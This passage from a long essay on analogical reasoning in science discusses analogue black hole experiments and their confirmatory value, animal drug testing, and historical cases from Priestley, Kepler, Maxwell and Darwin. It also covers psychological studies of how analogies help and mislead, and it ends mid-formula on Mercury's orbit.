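A well-known weakness of Hawking's derivation is that it relies on current theories at a scale where physicists expect them to fail. Traced back towards the horizon, the radiation's wavelength shrinks far below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. The fluid has a similar problem, because the sound's wavelength, traced back to the horizon, becomes shorter than the distance between atoms, and the fluid can no longer be treated as continuous. If the sound appears anyway, this breakdown doesn't prevent it, and perhaps the corresponding breakdown doesn't prevent a black hole from radiating.

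Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that analogue experiments could confirm Hawking radiation. Besides the matching equations, their argument needed a reason to think that small-scale details make no difference in either system, a property they called universality. Part of that reason came from Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, who had calculated in 2005 that, under certain conditions, such details hardly affect the radiation. The rest would come from finding the effect in several very different materials.

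Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, put the argument in terms of probability. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a shared mechanism makes horizons radiate, whatever they are made of. If the mechanism exists, each system has a 0.8 probability of radiating; if not, each has a 0.2 probability. Before any experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is

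(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5

The same sum gives 0.5 for the fluid. Now someone observes radiation from the fluid. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the shared mechanism becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

and the probability that black holes radiate becomes

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

The fluid is evidence about black holes even though it has no effect on them. Nautilus' *Can Analogies Reveal the Laws of Physics?* illustrates this kind of evidence with yellow fingers, which are evidence of heart disease because smoking causes both.

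Further experiments in other kinds of fluid add less and less:

| Kinds of fluid that radiate | Probability of shared mechanism | Probability that black holes radiate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.80 |

The ceiling is 0.80 because a black hole has only that probability of radiating even if the mechanism certainly exists. Dardashti and colleagues proved that there is always a limit of this kind, and concluded that even a huge range of fluid experiments would probably not be conclusive. They also found that people learn more from an experiment when the physics of the fluid is less well understood, because seeing an effect that everybody expected in that fluid adds little information.

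If whatever makes fluids radiate has no bearing on black holes, however, the probability that black holes radiate stays at 0.5 no matter how many fluid experiments are done. Dardashti and colleagues accept this. In their analysis, matching equations provide no confirmation unless there is also some reason to think that the two systems depend on a common assumption.

### The circularity objection

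Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that the link between the fluid and black holes is unjustified because it assumes that Hawking's framework, which applies quantum field theory to curved spacetime, describes real black holes. Well-tested physics supports the corresponding assumption for the fluid, but nobody has tested the assumption for black holes, and testing it is much of the reason for wanting to observe Hawking radiation. In their view, the experiments can show that anything the framework describes will radiate, but not that the framework describes black holes.

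They make the same complaint about the Bayesian version, which introduces the assumption as soon as it connects black holes to the shared mechanism. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. Suppose a functionalist thinks that any system organised in the right way is conscious, perhaps even the whole population of China, while a dualist gives this a probability of 0.01. If every conscious human counts as a confirming case, the dualist must grow steadily more confident that the population of China is conscious. The dualist will object that observing humans cannot answer that question.

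The fluid example can be extended to include this doubt. Let q be the probability that black holes share the fluids' mechanism at all, and suppose that otherwise their chance of radiating is 0.5 whatever the fluids do. After one successful experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is

0.5 + 0.18q

and no number of experiments can take it past 0.5 + 0.3q. Someone certain of the link gets 0.68 and 0.80, as before. Someone who gives the link a probability of 0.1 gets 0.518 and can never go above 0.53.

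The experiments do not change q, because the fluid was equally likely to radiate whether or not black holes share its mechanism. Crowther and colleagues are therefore right that work on fluids cannot settle whether black holes share it. Their stronger conclusion, that the experiments provide no confirmation at all, holds only if q is exactly zero. Not knowing whether a framework applies to black holes is a reason to make q small, but hardly a reason to set it to zero.

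### Replies since then

Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, defend analogue experiments by comparing their targets to stars. Nobody can reach the core of a star or manipulate the nuclear reactions there, yet physicists regard their account of those reactions as established. If inaccessibility ruled out confirmation, it would rule out confirming that account too. *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*, a 2022 talk from the University of Geneva, answered that the objection concerns one substantial assumption rather than induction in general. The assumption is that the laboratory system and the target are of the same type, and it needs independent support. The difference seems important because physicists have detected neutrinos from the sun's core but nothing comparable from the horizon of a black hole.

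Bartha's articulation model requires a connection that could hold in both domains. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha (2022) distinguishes arguments by the background generalisation behind them. Some only aim at a possible generalisation, while others draw on one that people have partly worked out, which can make the two domains moderately correlated. On this view, the link between the domains is a matter of degree, much as it is with q.

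In the most recent full reply, *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) reject both sides. They agree with the critics that universality calculations don't establish the link, because the conditions for those calculations may not hold for black holes. For the same reason, they give little weight to the mere variety of fluids. But they think physicists know of similarities between the fluids and black holes that don't depend on Hawking's framework. For example, both have horizons that trap waves, the waves in both have a maximum speed, and small-scale physics may upset the simple description of both. They think these similarities allow a fluid experiment to ease the worry about tiny wavelengths and so give Hawking's prediction limited support, but that significant confirmation would still have to come from elsewhere, such as direct observation.

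Nappo and Cangiotti answer the charge of circularity by citing Galileo, who inferred mountains on the Moon from its shadows without first confirming that light travels in straight lines there. If an argument could never use an unconfirmed assumption about its target, Galileo's would have been worthless. This is a good answer to a blanket ban on such assumptions, but Galileo's was much safer. People had seen light cast shadows everywhere they had looked, whereas nobody has observed how quantum fields behave at the horizon of a black hole. The fluid experiments probably deserve a little weight, but it is hard to say how much while nobody can carry out the only independent check.

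### Animal tests, where people can check the target

Testing drugs on animals relies on the same kind of inference from an accessible system to another, but here there is independent evidence that the two systems are alike. Mice and humans have common ancestors and share much of their biology. Researchers can also eventually give the drug to people and see whether the inference was right, as it was with meperidine. A single success is little evidence that the practice is reliable, but there are enough other cases to count how often the inference holds.

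Ineichen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. They counted how many of the treatments tested in animals reached each later stage:

| Stage | Share of treatments |
|---|---|
| Any study in humans | 50% |
| Randomised controlled trial | 40% |
| Approval by a regulator | 5% |

A treatment can fail to win approval because it has side effects, works no better than an existing drug, or runs out of funding, so the last figure does not mean that animals mislead researchers 95 per cent of the time. Approval also took about ten years, so some of the newer treatments may not have had time. When Ineichen and colleagues compared results directly, positive findings in animals agreed with those in human studies 86 per cent of the time.

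Neither figure alone shows how strongly an animal test confirms that a drug will work in people. A 5 per cent chance of approval is low, but it could still be much higher than the chance for a compound picked at random, and then the test would have confirmed a hypothesis that remains improbable. If 86 per cent of human studies came out positive whatever had happened in the animals, the animal results would carry no information, despite the 86 per cent agreement.

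To measure how strongly success in animals confirms that a drug will work in people, researchers would need to compare how often drugs work in people after succeeding in animals and after failing in them. They have little data on the drugs that failed, because there is rarely a good reason, and often no ethical way, to give those drugs to people.

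## What have analogies contributed to scientific discovery?

An analogy can lead a scientist to the right idea even if it provides little evidence for that idea. Joseph Priestley, an eighteenth-century chemist who also studied electricity, believed that analogy had helped with every discovery not made by accident. That is probably an exaggeration, but his own work includes a good example.

### Priestley and the hollow shell

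In the 1760s nobody had established how the force between electric charges changes with distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Priestley started from the fact that a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical force on objects inside it. Gravity behaves the same way, since a uniform hollow shell exerts no net pull on objects inside it. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley suggested that electrical force does too.

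To see why the square matters, picture an object inside the shell and a narrow double cone with its point at the object. The cone cuts a small patch out of the wall on each side. If one patch is twice as far away as the other, it has four times the area and so four times the mass. How strongly it pulls depends on the law of force:

| Force weakens as | Pull of the far patch compared with the near one |
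|---|---|
| 1/distance | 4 × 1/2 = 2 |
| 1/distance² | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1/distance³ | 4 × 1/8 = 1/2 |

The two pulls cancel only in the second row. Priestley replaced mass with charge and had to allow for repulsion, but pushes cancel in the same way as pulls.

His argument picked out one law from the many that fitted what people then knew, which is what prima facie plausibility means. Henry Cavendish tested the law in the 1770s with a more sensitive version of the shell experiment. He found that the exponent of the distance was within a fiftieth of 2, but he did not publish the result. In 1785 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force directly with a twisting wire and found the same law. Coulomb's test was more independent than Cavendish's because it did not use the argument about shells.

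### Kepler and a force from the sun

Priestley could borrow an existing law, but Johannes Kepler first had to work out what kind of cause he was looking for. In 1596 he noticed that the outer planets take longer to go round the sun than their longer paths can explain, so they must also move more slowly. He reasoned that either each planet had its own moving soul, and the distant ones were weaker, or a single soul in the sun moved them all and its influence faded with distance. He preferred the second idea. Sunlight was an example of something that crosses space from the sun and weakens in an orderly way.

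Gentner, Brem and colleagues (1997), in *Analogical Reasoning and Conceptual Change*, followed this comparison through Kepler's books. He inferred that the sun's "motive power" thins out by spreading and that none of it gets lost on the way. He contrasted it with smells, which use up the substance they come from. He also discussed the differences between light and the motive power at length:

| Difference | Kepler's response |
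|---|---|
| He believed that light acts instantly, but planets take time to move. | Both arrive instantly. Light only has to act on a surface, while the motive power has to move a whole body, which takes time. |
| An opaque body blocks light, but planets don't stop during an eclipse. | Light and the motive power must be different things. |
| Light weakens with the square of the distance, but his theory needed a power that weakens in simple proportion to distance. | The motive power spreads only in a plane. |

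The last response depends on geometry. Light spreads over a sphere of area 4πr², so it weakens as 1/r². Something that spreads only in a flat disc spreads around a circle of circumference 2πr, so it weakens as 1/r. Kepler needed the 1/r result because he thought, as Aristotle had, that a body moves only while something pushes it, at a speed proportional to the push.

Newton later rejected that assumption. In his theory, planets keep moving by themselves and the sun's pull bends their paths inwards. This pull weakens as 1/r², as light does. The simplest version of the analogy would therefore have worked for gravity, but Kepler had dismissed it to fit a mistaken theory of motion. Listing the differences between two domains is good practice, but how a reasoner handles them depends on their other beliefs.

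Kepler tested his ideas against Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A circular orbit differed from the observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's apparent width, and Kepler eventually replaced the circle with an ellipse. His system improved predictions of the planets' positions nearly a hundredfold. That success supports his account of the orbits' shape and the planets' changing speeds, but it doesn't show that the sun pushes planets along. Only the more general part of his comparison with light lasted, the idea that a physical influence from the sun governs how planets move and weakens with distance.

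Gentner and colleagues think the analogy shaped Kepler's thinking, partly because he recorded his mistakes so openly, but he might have come up with it afterwards to explain his theory. In notes he added to his first book in 1621, he wrote that he had once believed a soul moved the planets, and that comparing how its influence and sunlight both weaken with distance had led him to think of a physical force instead. This is good evidence, although he was looking back over 25 years, and the historian Bruce Stephenson argued that Kepler wrote his confessional account of the work on Mars partly to win astronomers over. Gentner and colleagues also gave SME some of Kepler's beliefs about light, and the program produced inferences much like his. But they chose those beliefs knowing what he had concluded, so the result shows only that the analogy could have led him to his conclusions.

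### Maxwell's fluid and his idle wheels

Michael Faraday had pictured electric and magnetic forces as lines running through space. In 1855–56 James Clerk Maxwell expressed this picture mathematically by imagining an incompressible fluid flowing along the lines.

| Imaginary fluid (source) | Electricity (target) |
|---|---|
| Direction of flow | Direction of the force |
| Speed of flow | Strength of the force |
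| Resistance of the material the fluid passes through | Effect of the insulating material between charged bodies |

If the fluid pours out of a single point, the same volume has to cross every sphere around that point each second. Therefore

speed × 4πr² = constant

and the speed falls as 1/r², like the force from an electric charge.

Maxwell did not think that electricity was this fluid. He was using a physical analogy, by which he meant a partial similarity between the laws of two sciences that makes each illustrate the other (quoted in Howard 2012, *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*). *Maxwell's contrived analogy* adds that he built an artificial system to suit his needs rather than borrowing an existing physical one. The fluid was better known than electricity only because he had decided how it behaved.

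In his second model, of 1861–62, Maxwell imagined a magnetic field as a medium full of tiny vortices. Two neighbours turning the same way would rub against each other where they met, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels between gears. The spinning corresponded to magnetism and the movement of the particles to electric current. He then argued, partly for mechanical reasons, that the medium had to be somewhat elastic. An electric force could therefore shift the particles slightly even in an insulator, and a changing shift would act like a current, known as the displacement current.

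The older law said that a current produces a magnetic field around it. In modern notation, and for a loop in empty space, Maxwell's addition is the second term in the brackets:

magnetic field added up around a loop = μ₀ × (current through the loop + ε₀ × rate of change of electric flux through the loop)

Here μ₀ and ε₀ are constants, and the electric flux measures how much electric field passes through the loop. For example, when a current charges two metal plates, no charge crosses the gap between them, but the growing electric field in the gap produces a magnetic field just as a current would.

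With this term, a changing electric field produces a magnetic one and vice versa, so the disturbance can travel as a wave. Maxwell calculated the wave's speed from electrical measurements, and his result was within 2 per cent of the measured speed of light. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* (Nappo, 2021) dates the experimental confirmation of such waves to 1887, when Heinrich Hertz began producing them in the laboratory. Neither the speed comparison nor Hertz's experiments depended on vortices.

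### Did the model produce the displacement current?

Historians and philosophers disagree about what Maxwell's vortices contributed. Bartha lists Mary Hesse, Daniel Siegel, Margaret Morrison and Nancy Nersessian among those who have debated the question. Nersessian thinks the model generated the new idea. In *Maxwell and "the Method of Physical Analogy"*, she objects to commentators who dismissed Maxwell's analogies as "merely suggestive". *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science* (Nersessian, 2002) treats his drawing of the vortices and wheels as part of the reasoning, because he gave instructions for imagining it in motion.

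Siegel also thinks the model played a large part, but doubts that it was an analogy. He thinks Maxwell was by then proposing the vortices as an explanation of what magnetism is. Nappo replies that Maxwell used the same method in both papers, and that his analogies could support new conclusions as well as illustrate old ones. Maxwell's own words offer some support for both views. He hoped that if one hypothesis connected enough phenomena, "we shall have found a theory". But he also called the vortices an "imaginary system", and said he was not suggesting that the rolling particles exist in nature.

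The order of events suggests that the model helped Maxwell develop the theory as well as illustrate it. The fluid of 1855–56 had no elasticity and didn't lead to the displacement current, while the 1861–62 model had elasticity and did. But the model wasn't the only possible route, because physicists can also derive the displacement current from the conservation of charge. Maxwell later presented the theory without the wheels. In a paper that Davies (1999) summarises, Nersessian notes that Maxwell's final laws no longer map back onto the mechanical systems he had used to construct them.

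### Analogies that exist only in the equations

Maxwell had a mechanism to picture, but the philosopher Mark Steiner pointed out that many important analogies in early twentieth-century physics had none. He called an analogy "Pythagorean" if it depended on a mathematical similarity with no known physical basis at the time.

His example is the way Erwin Schrödinger arrived at a wave equation for particles moving close to the speed of light. In textbook form, the reasoning starts with a slow particle, whose energy E, momentum p and mass m obey

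E = p²/2m

Schrödinger's ordinary equation results from replacing E and p with instructions to differentiate a wave, ψ:

E → iħ ∂/∂t and p → −iħ ∂/∂x

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x²

where ħ is a constant and i is the square root of −1. For a fast particle, relativity gives a different relation, with c as the speed of light:

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴

Making the same replacements gives

−ħ² ∂²ψ/∂t² = −ħ²c² ∂²ψ/∂x² + m²c⁴ψ

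This equation got the fine detail of hydrogen's spectrum wrong, but physicists later found that it correctly describes particles without spin. Steiner was puzzled that such a manipulation of symbols worked, or even seemed plausible beforehand.

Bartha's articulation model requires a connection that could hold in the target. He replies that such reasoning can be broken into steps, at least one of which has a physical basis. Here that step might be the link between energy and frequency, which physicists had found in light and Louis de Broglie had extended to matter. Applying iħ ∂/∂t to a simple wave of definite frequency just multiplies the wave by its energy, so replacing energy with this operator isn't arbitrary. Extending the replacement to fast particles was still a guess based on form.

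Doreen Fraser offers a harder case for Bartha. Renormalisation group methods describe how a system looks as one ignores more and more of its fine detail. Physicists use them in statistical mechanics, for example to study a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. They also use them in quantum field theory, to study how the strength of a force between particles changes with energy. Analogies between the two fields were crucial in developing these methods, yet the fields differ physically. In the magnet, heat causes the fluctuations, and the magnet's atoms set a smallest scale. In field theory, the fluctuations are quantum, and nobody has found a smallest scale. Fraser concludes that the reasoning depended entirely on mathematical form.

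A shared equation is less mysterious when it follows from a few assumptions that both systems meet. The inverse-square laws for light and for Maxwell's fluid, for instance, both hold because something spreads over a sphere without being lost. Renormalisation may be a similar case, since a method designed to ignore fine detail should transfer between systems that differ in it. Shared assumptions explain less of Schrödinger's success. Michael Liston suggested that physicists may trust formal analogies because such analogies have worked before, but nobody has said which features the successful ones share. *Maxwell's Method of Physical Analogy and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* treats the recurrence of the same equations in unrelated systems as part of the wider puzzle of why mathematics suits physics so well.

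### Darwin's modest claim

Charles Darwin compared natural selection to the work of breeders, who change a breed by choosing which animals reproduce. He kept the idea that small inherited differences add up when some individuals leave more offspring than others, but replaced the breeder with the struggle for existence, which involves no purpose or choice.

Darwin thought the comparison proved little. In an 1860 letter to the botanist John Henslow, he wrote that it made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", even when combined with what people knew about variation and the struggle for existence. For Darwin, the real test was whether the hypothesis explained many other facts, and he thought it did. Some scholars reject this reading of his argument, but it fits the usual pattern, in which an analogy suggests a hypothesis and later evidence tests it. Biologists have since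 observed natural selection directly. Peter and Rosemary Grant, for example, measured an increase in the average beak size of finches on a Galápagos island after a drought in 1977.

### What molecular biologists do in meetings

All these cases come from written records, most of them produced after the work was done. Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, describes an attempt to record analogies as scientists made them. He spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, recording their weekly meetings and interviewing people before and after. Two people coded 16 of the meetings, four from each laboratory. They counted an analogy only if the speaker used it to explain something or to transfer a feature from one thing to another, so saying that two things were alike did not qualify.

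They found 99 analogies, about six per meeting:

| Where the source came from | Number | Example | How scientists found or used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same organism | 40 | HIV in the body and a version made in the laboratory | 31 recalled a specific case, usually an earlier experiment in the same laboratory |
| Another organism | 57 | A gene in malaria and a similar gene in clams | The usual source of new hypotheses; 31 came from comparing gene sequences |
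| Outside biology | 2 | A chance laboratory result and a monkey typing Shakespeare | Both explained something to colleagues |

Of the analogies, 45 explained something, often a method. Another 23 helped to form a hypothesis, 21 helped to design an experiment, and 10 helped to fix an experiment that had gone wrong.

Near analogies dominated partly because these scientists had a way around the retrieval problem. They could search a database for genes with similar sequences whose function was already known. Their knowledge of biological mechanisms also led them to organisms that used the same mechanism. In *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, Dunbar and Blanchette stress that scientists often relied on structural similarities, unlike people in many laboratory studies of memory.

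Near sources are also more useful once found. Genes with similar sequences usually share an ancestor and often do similar jobs, so an inference from one to the other is less likely to fail because of an important difference between them. A scientist can also borrow the earlier researchers' methods along with their conclusion. A distant source like the monkey at the typewriter can illustrate a point about chance, but it doesn't help a scientist choose the next experiment.

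Counting analogies doesn't measure their importance, since a distant analogy might matter greatly even if a scientist uses one only once in a career. Dunbar's best answer to this objection is a discovery he happened to record. A researcher had expected one kind of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but found both kinds in both places. The group concluded that entering an organ and starting a disease there must be separate processes. They reached this conclusion using several analogies, all to the same organism or other organisms. The case shows that a major change of ideas can happen without a distant analogy, but not how often it does.

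### The analogies that histories leave out

When Dunbar asked a week, a month, three months and nine months later, the researcher who made that discovery did not remember the analogies that had come up spontaneously in the meeting. Researchers often leave such steps out of their laboratory notebooks too, so a historian working from the notebooks would probably have missed the analogies.

Distant analogies may seem more important in histories of science than they were in the work itself, because a vivid comparison is easier to remember, even if it came later as an explanation. Dunbar cites historians who doubt that the solar system helped Rutherford develop his model of the atom, or that the image of a snake led August Kekulé to the ring structure of benzene. According to Dunbar, Holyoak and Thagard's list of the most important scientific analogies of the past 2,000 years contains few distant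 ones.

Histories also favour analogies that led to something true. Kepler is a partial exception because he published his failures, and historians do study some other famous failures, such as the search for musical ratios in the light from hydrogen. Maxwell, Darwin and the others show that analogies can lead to important discoveries, but most failed analogies left no record, so nobody can tell from such cases how often a promising analogy turns out to be right.

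Recording meetings avoids relying on scientists' memories, but it only partly removes selection bias. Dunbar chose laboratories known for innovative research, and he counted how often scientists used analogies, not how many of the resulting hypotheses turned out to be true. To get a better estimate, researchers would need to record every analogical hypothesis when someone proposes it and track whether it turns out to be true, even if everyone else forgets it.

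## How do analogies mislead students, problem solvers and scientists?

An analogy can go wrong at any step from retrieval to evaluation. People seldom record their failed analogies, but psychologists can produce such failures deliberately by setting problems whose answers they already know. Other evidence comes from some well-documented mistakes in medicine, astronomy and physics. Each kind of mistake needs a different check, and the people who made the mistake could not always have done that check.

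### Applying the wrong source

Negative transfer means doing worse on a new problem because of an unsuitable earlier one. In 1984 the psychologist Brian Ross taught people with no training in statistics some rules of elementary probability, each with an example problem. *Abstract Knowledge and Reliance on Similarity in Statistical Problem Solving* (Micco, 1993) describes one example, in which readers of a film magazine chose baby photographs of actresses. Some of the later test problems told a new story. Others told a story similar to an earlier example, such as newspaper readers choosing baby photographs of Canadian prime ministers, but used either the same rule as that example or a different one. Compared with a new story, a similar story helped people when the rule was the same and hurt them when it was different.

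Two of Ross's rules are especially easy to confuse. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick 3 photographs out of 10 if the order matters. If it doesn't, there are only 720 ÷ 6 = 120, because each set of three can be arranged in six orders. A student who remembers the photographs but forgets to check whether order matters can be wrong by a factor of six.

Students who are good at mathematics also make this kind of mistake. In 1988 Laura Novick gave students a problem that looked like an earlier one but needed a different method. According to Micco, 54 per cent of the students with high mathematical ability, whom Novick called experts, used the right method and the other 46 per cent used the old one. Among the novices, 22 per cent used the right method. Micco also writes that the wrong method was more common in both groups, which contradicts the figure for the experts, so these percentages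 are only a rough guide.

Novick's experts may not have understood the rule, so Micco trained people in probability and confirmed that they understood it before testing them. They still chose the wrong procedure more often when the story reminded them of a problem with a related rule than when the story was new. Micco suggests that people look for a procedure by remembering an example because it is easy, even when they could work from the rule.

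Doctors may also judge new cases by their resemblance to earlier ones. Micco describes a 1991 study by Brooks, Norman and Allen in which family doctors, with an average of 15 years' experience, saw photographs of skin disorders with their diagnoses. Two weeks later they were more likely to choose the right diagnosis for a new photograph if it looked like the earlier example of that disorder. The resemblance helped here, but the same habit would mislead a doctor when two different disorders look alike.

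To catch this mistake, the solver has to work out what the old method depended on, such as whether order matters, and check for it in the new problem. Ross's beginners probably didn't know enough to do this, but Micco's trained participants did. Experiments rarely test whether people know when *not* to use a method. *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition* (Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of 43 transfer studies, only two of which mentioned negative transfer.

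### Using the right source wrongly

Even with a suitable source, people can match its parts to the wrong parts of the target. In a 1987 experiment, Ross gave people the correct formula and asked them only to put the numbers in the right places. In one example, prizes go to golfers chosen at random, so the golfers are the pool being chosen from. In a later problem, fishermen choose prizes at random, so the prizes are the pool. People tended to put the fishermen in the golfers' place in the formula because both are people. Checking the problem for who or what was being chosen would have prevented the mistake.

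A correct mapping can also fail to produce a solution, because the old method may need changes. In *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students to solve a problem about a vegetable garden and then gave them one about a marching band. Some students also received hints showing which numbers corresponded.

| | Garden (source) | Band (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the same remainder when divided by | 10, 4 and 5 | 12, 8 and 3 |
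| That remainder | 2 | 1 |
| Divides exactly by | 6 | 5 |
| Which number to find | The smallest | One between 45 and 200 |

In the garden problem, the smallest number divisible by 10, 4 and 5 is 20. Adding 2 to its multiples gives 22, 42 and so on, and 42 is the first of these divisible by 6. In the band problem, the corresponding number is 24, and adding 1 to its multiples gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. A student who copies the garden solution too closely might stop at 25, the first of these divisible by 5, but the band has at least 45 members, so the answer is 145.

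Novick and Holyoak found that adaptation was a major source of difficulty and that correct mapping did not guarantee success. The answer to a problem like this one is easy to check by putting it back into the question and seeing whether it meets every condition.

### Seeing only what the source makes obvious

The choice of source also affects which inferences are easy to make. People often picture electricity as flowing water, but also as a crowd moving through corridors. In the crowd picture, voltage is how hard the crowd pushes and a resistor is a narrow gate. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether people reason from these pictures or only borrow their vocabulary.

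They asked how the current changes when a simple circuit gains a second battery or a second resistor. The table shows the answers for identical 6-volt batteries and 3-ohm resistors.

| Circuit | Current | A picture that makes it clear |
|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 2 amps | |
| Two batteries in series (end to end) | 4 amps | A tank on top of another doubles the height of the water, and so the pressure |
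| Two batteries in parallel (side by side) | 2 amps | Two tanks at the same level give no more pressure than one |
| Two resistors in series | 1 amp | The crowd has to get through one gate and then another |
| Two resistors in parallel | 4 amps | Twice as many people can get through two gates side by side |

Gentner and Gentner expected people who pictured electric current as flowing water to do better with batteries, and those who pictured it as a moving crowd to do better with resistors. A crowd has no obvious counterpart to two batteries side by side. Someone picturing water may see two resistors as two obstacles and conclude that the resistors must reduce the flow however they are arranged.

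Of the 36 students in the first experiment, 7 understood how water behaves and consistently used the water picture, while 8 consistently used the crowd. Their answers showed the expected pattern, which Gentner and Gentner report as statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. However, their test statistic of 4.53 is slightly below the 4.67 needed for a group this size.

In the second experiment, they taught each of 18 people one of three analogies for electric current. Seven learned about a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker, six about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir. When asked about parallel resistors, the mice group said 93 per cent of the time that the current would be at least as great as with one resistor, compared with 63 per cent for the two water groups. This measure was lenient, because the current is actually greater. On a stricter measure,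 the mice group was right 71 per cent of the time, the pump group 50 per cent and the reservoir group 40 per cent, but these differences could have been due to chance.

The prediction about batteries failed. The reservoir group did no better than the others with parallel batteries because its members didn't understand reservoirs. They correctly answered only 35 per cent of the questions about water flow itself. An analogy can't supply knowledge of the source that a person lacks. Dinsmore and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Nearly 11 per cent of their 178 participants couldn't solve the first problem even after studying it, so they had nothing to transfer.

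These small experiments suggest that people reason from such pictures, but they don't show how large the effect is. In a clearer example from an interview, a person who was thinking of water predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd, the same person quickly saw that two gates would let twice as many people through.

Two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one, so the water analogy didn't really cause the mistake in the first answer. Thinking through what the water would do, or trying it with two drinking straws, would have exposed the error. Trying a second analogy also helps, because if the two give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong.

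### Carrying an inference too far

A critical difference between the source and target is harder to notice when it involves a factor that the source leaves out. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) interviewed medical students and traced several of their misunderstandings to analogies. The most serious misunderstanding was about why hearts fail.

A single fibre of skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs, pulls harder as it lengthens, but its pull then levels off, and falls if the fibre stretches too far. The heart pumps more when more blood fills it, and its output also levels off. Because graphs of the two start out so much alike, many students assumed that the heart's output must eventually fall too. They concluded that the heart fails because blood has overstretched it, as a balloon goes slack after too much stretching.

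| | Skeletal muscle fibre (source) | Heart (target) |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Pulls harder as it lengthens | Pumps more as it fills |
| Then | Levels off | Levels off |
| When stretched further | Pulls less | The body's limits keep it from reaching this point |
| Activation | Always full | Varies, and weakens in heart failure |

According to Spiro and colleagues, the students had cause and effect reversed. A failing heart gets bigger because it is failing. The main problem is in activation, the chemical process that makes the muscle contract. Activation doesn't vary in the skeletal fibre, so the analogy gives students no reason to consider it.

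The correct account already existed, so the students could have checked the analogy by looking at how a whole heart behaves. Spiro and colleagues suggest that they didn't because the graphs had similar shapes, both tissues were called muscle, and it seemed natural that a whole organ would work like its parts. Each of these made the others more convincing. Some doctors and textbooks made the same mistake, so consulting them would not always have helped.

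Knowing that an analogy is imperfect may not be enough to avoid being misled by it. Comparing blood vessels to household pipes explains how a narrow vessel resists flow, but it leaves out how flow is affected by the vessels stretching and the heart pumping in beats. Students knew that blood vessels stretch, but they still explained the effect of stretching as if all that mattered was the vessel's width, which is what matters in a pipe. Spiro and colleagues report that such mistakes persisted even when teachers and textbooks had warned about the analogy's limits.

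To remedy this, they add further analogies, each of which corrects something in the earlier ones. Their example is muscle fibres, which contract when tiny arms inside them pull filaments towards the middle.

| Analogy | What it explains | What is still missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms produce the force | The arms don't all pull in unison |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The pull is towards the middle | Oars slip through water, but the arms grip a filament |
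| A turnbuckle, which draws two rods together as it turns | The filaments move without getting shorter, and can move only so far | It has no separate arms |
| A woven finger trap | The fibre gets thinner as it stretches, and can stretch only so far | Nothing in it produces force |
| A galley whose officer calls out which rowers should pull | Only some of the arms work at any one time | Where the arms get their energy |

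Students keep all of these in mind as overlapping images and use whichever one suits the question. This seems sensible, but Spiro and colleagues had not finished testing it formally. They also give no figures in this work for how common the mistakes were.

Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more optimistic about single analogies. They think comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen can be valuable if the teacher recognises where the comparison fails. Kitchens don't reproduce by dividing, for example. The two views are compatible, because Spiro and colleagues also approve of simple analogies for beginners. They worry about students who later need a fuller understanding but never get past the first comparison.

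### From Neptune to Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers had a harder problem, because nobody yet knew about the difference that mattered. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

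In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun. The pull of the other planets accounted for all but about 38 seconds of arc per century of this movement, a figure that later astronomers raised to 43. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. When an amateur astronomer reported a dark spot crossing the sun, Le Verrier took it to be a planet, which became known as Vulcan.

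| | Uranus (source) | Mercury (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | It strays from its predicted path | Its closest point to the sun moves too fast |
| Proposed cause | An unseen planet further out | An unseen planet further in |
| Result of the search | Neptune | Nothing that anyone could confirm |
| Actual cause | Neptune's gravity | A small error in Newton's theory |

Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915 without a new planet. In this theory, the closest point of an orbit moves forward even if the sun is the only thing pulling on the planet. The angle, in radians, is

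advance per orbit = 6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)]

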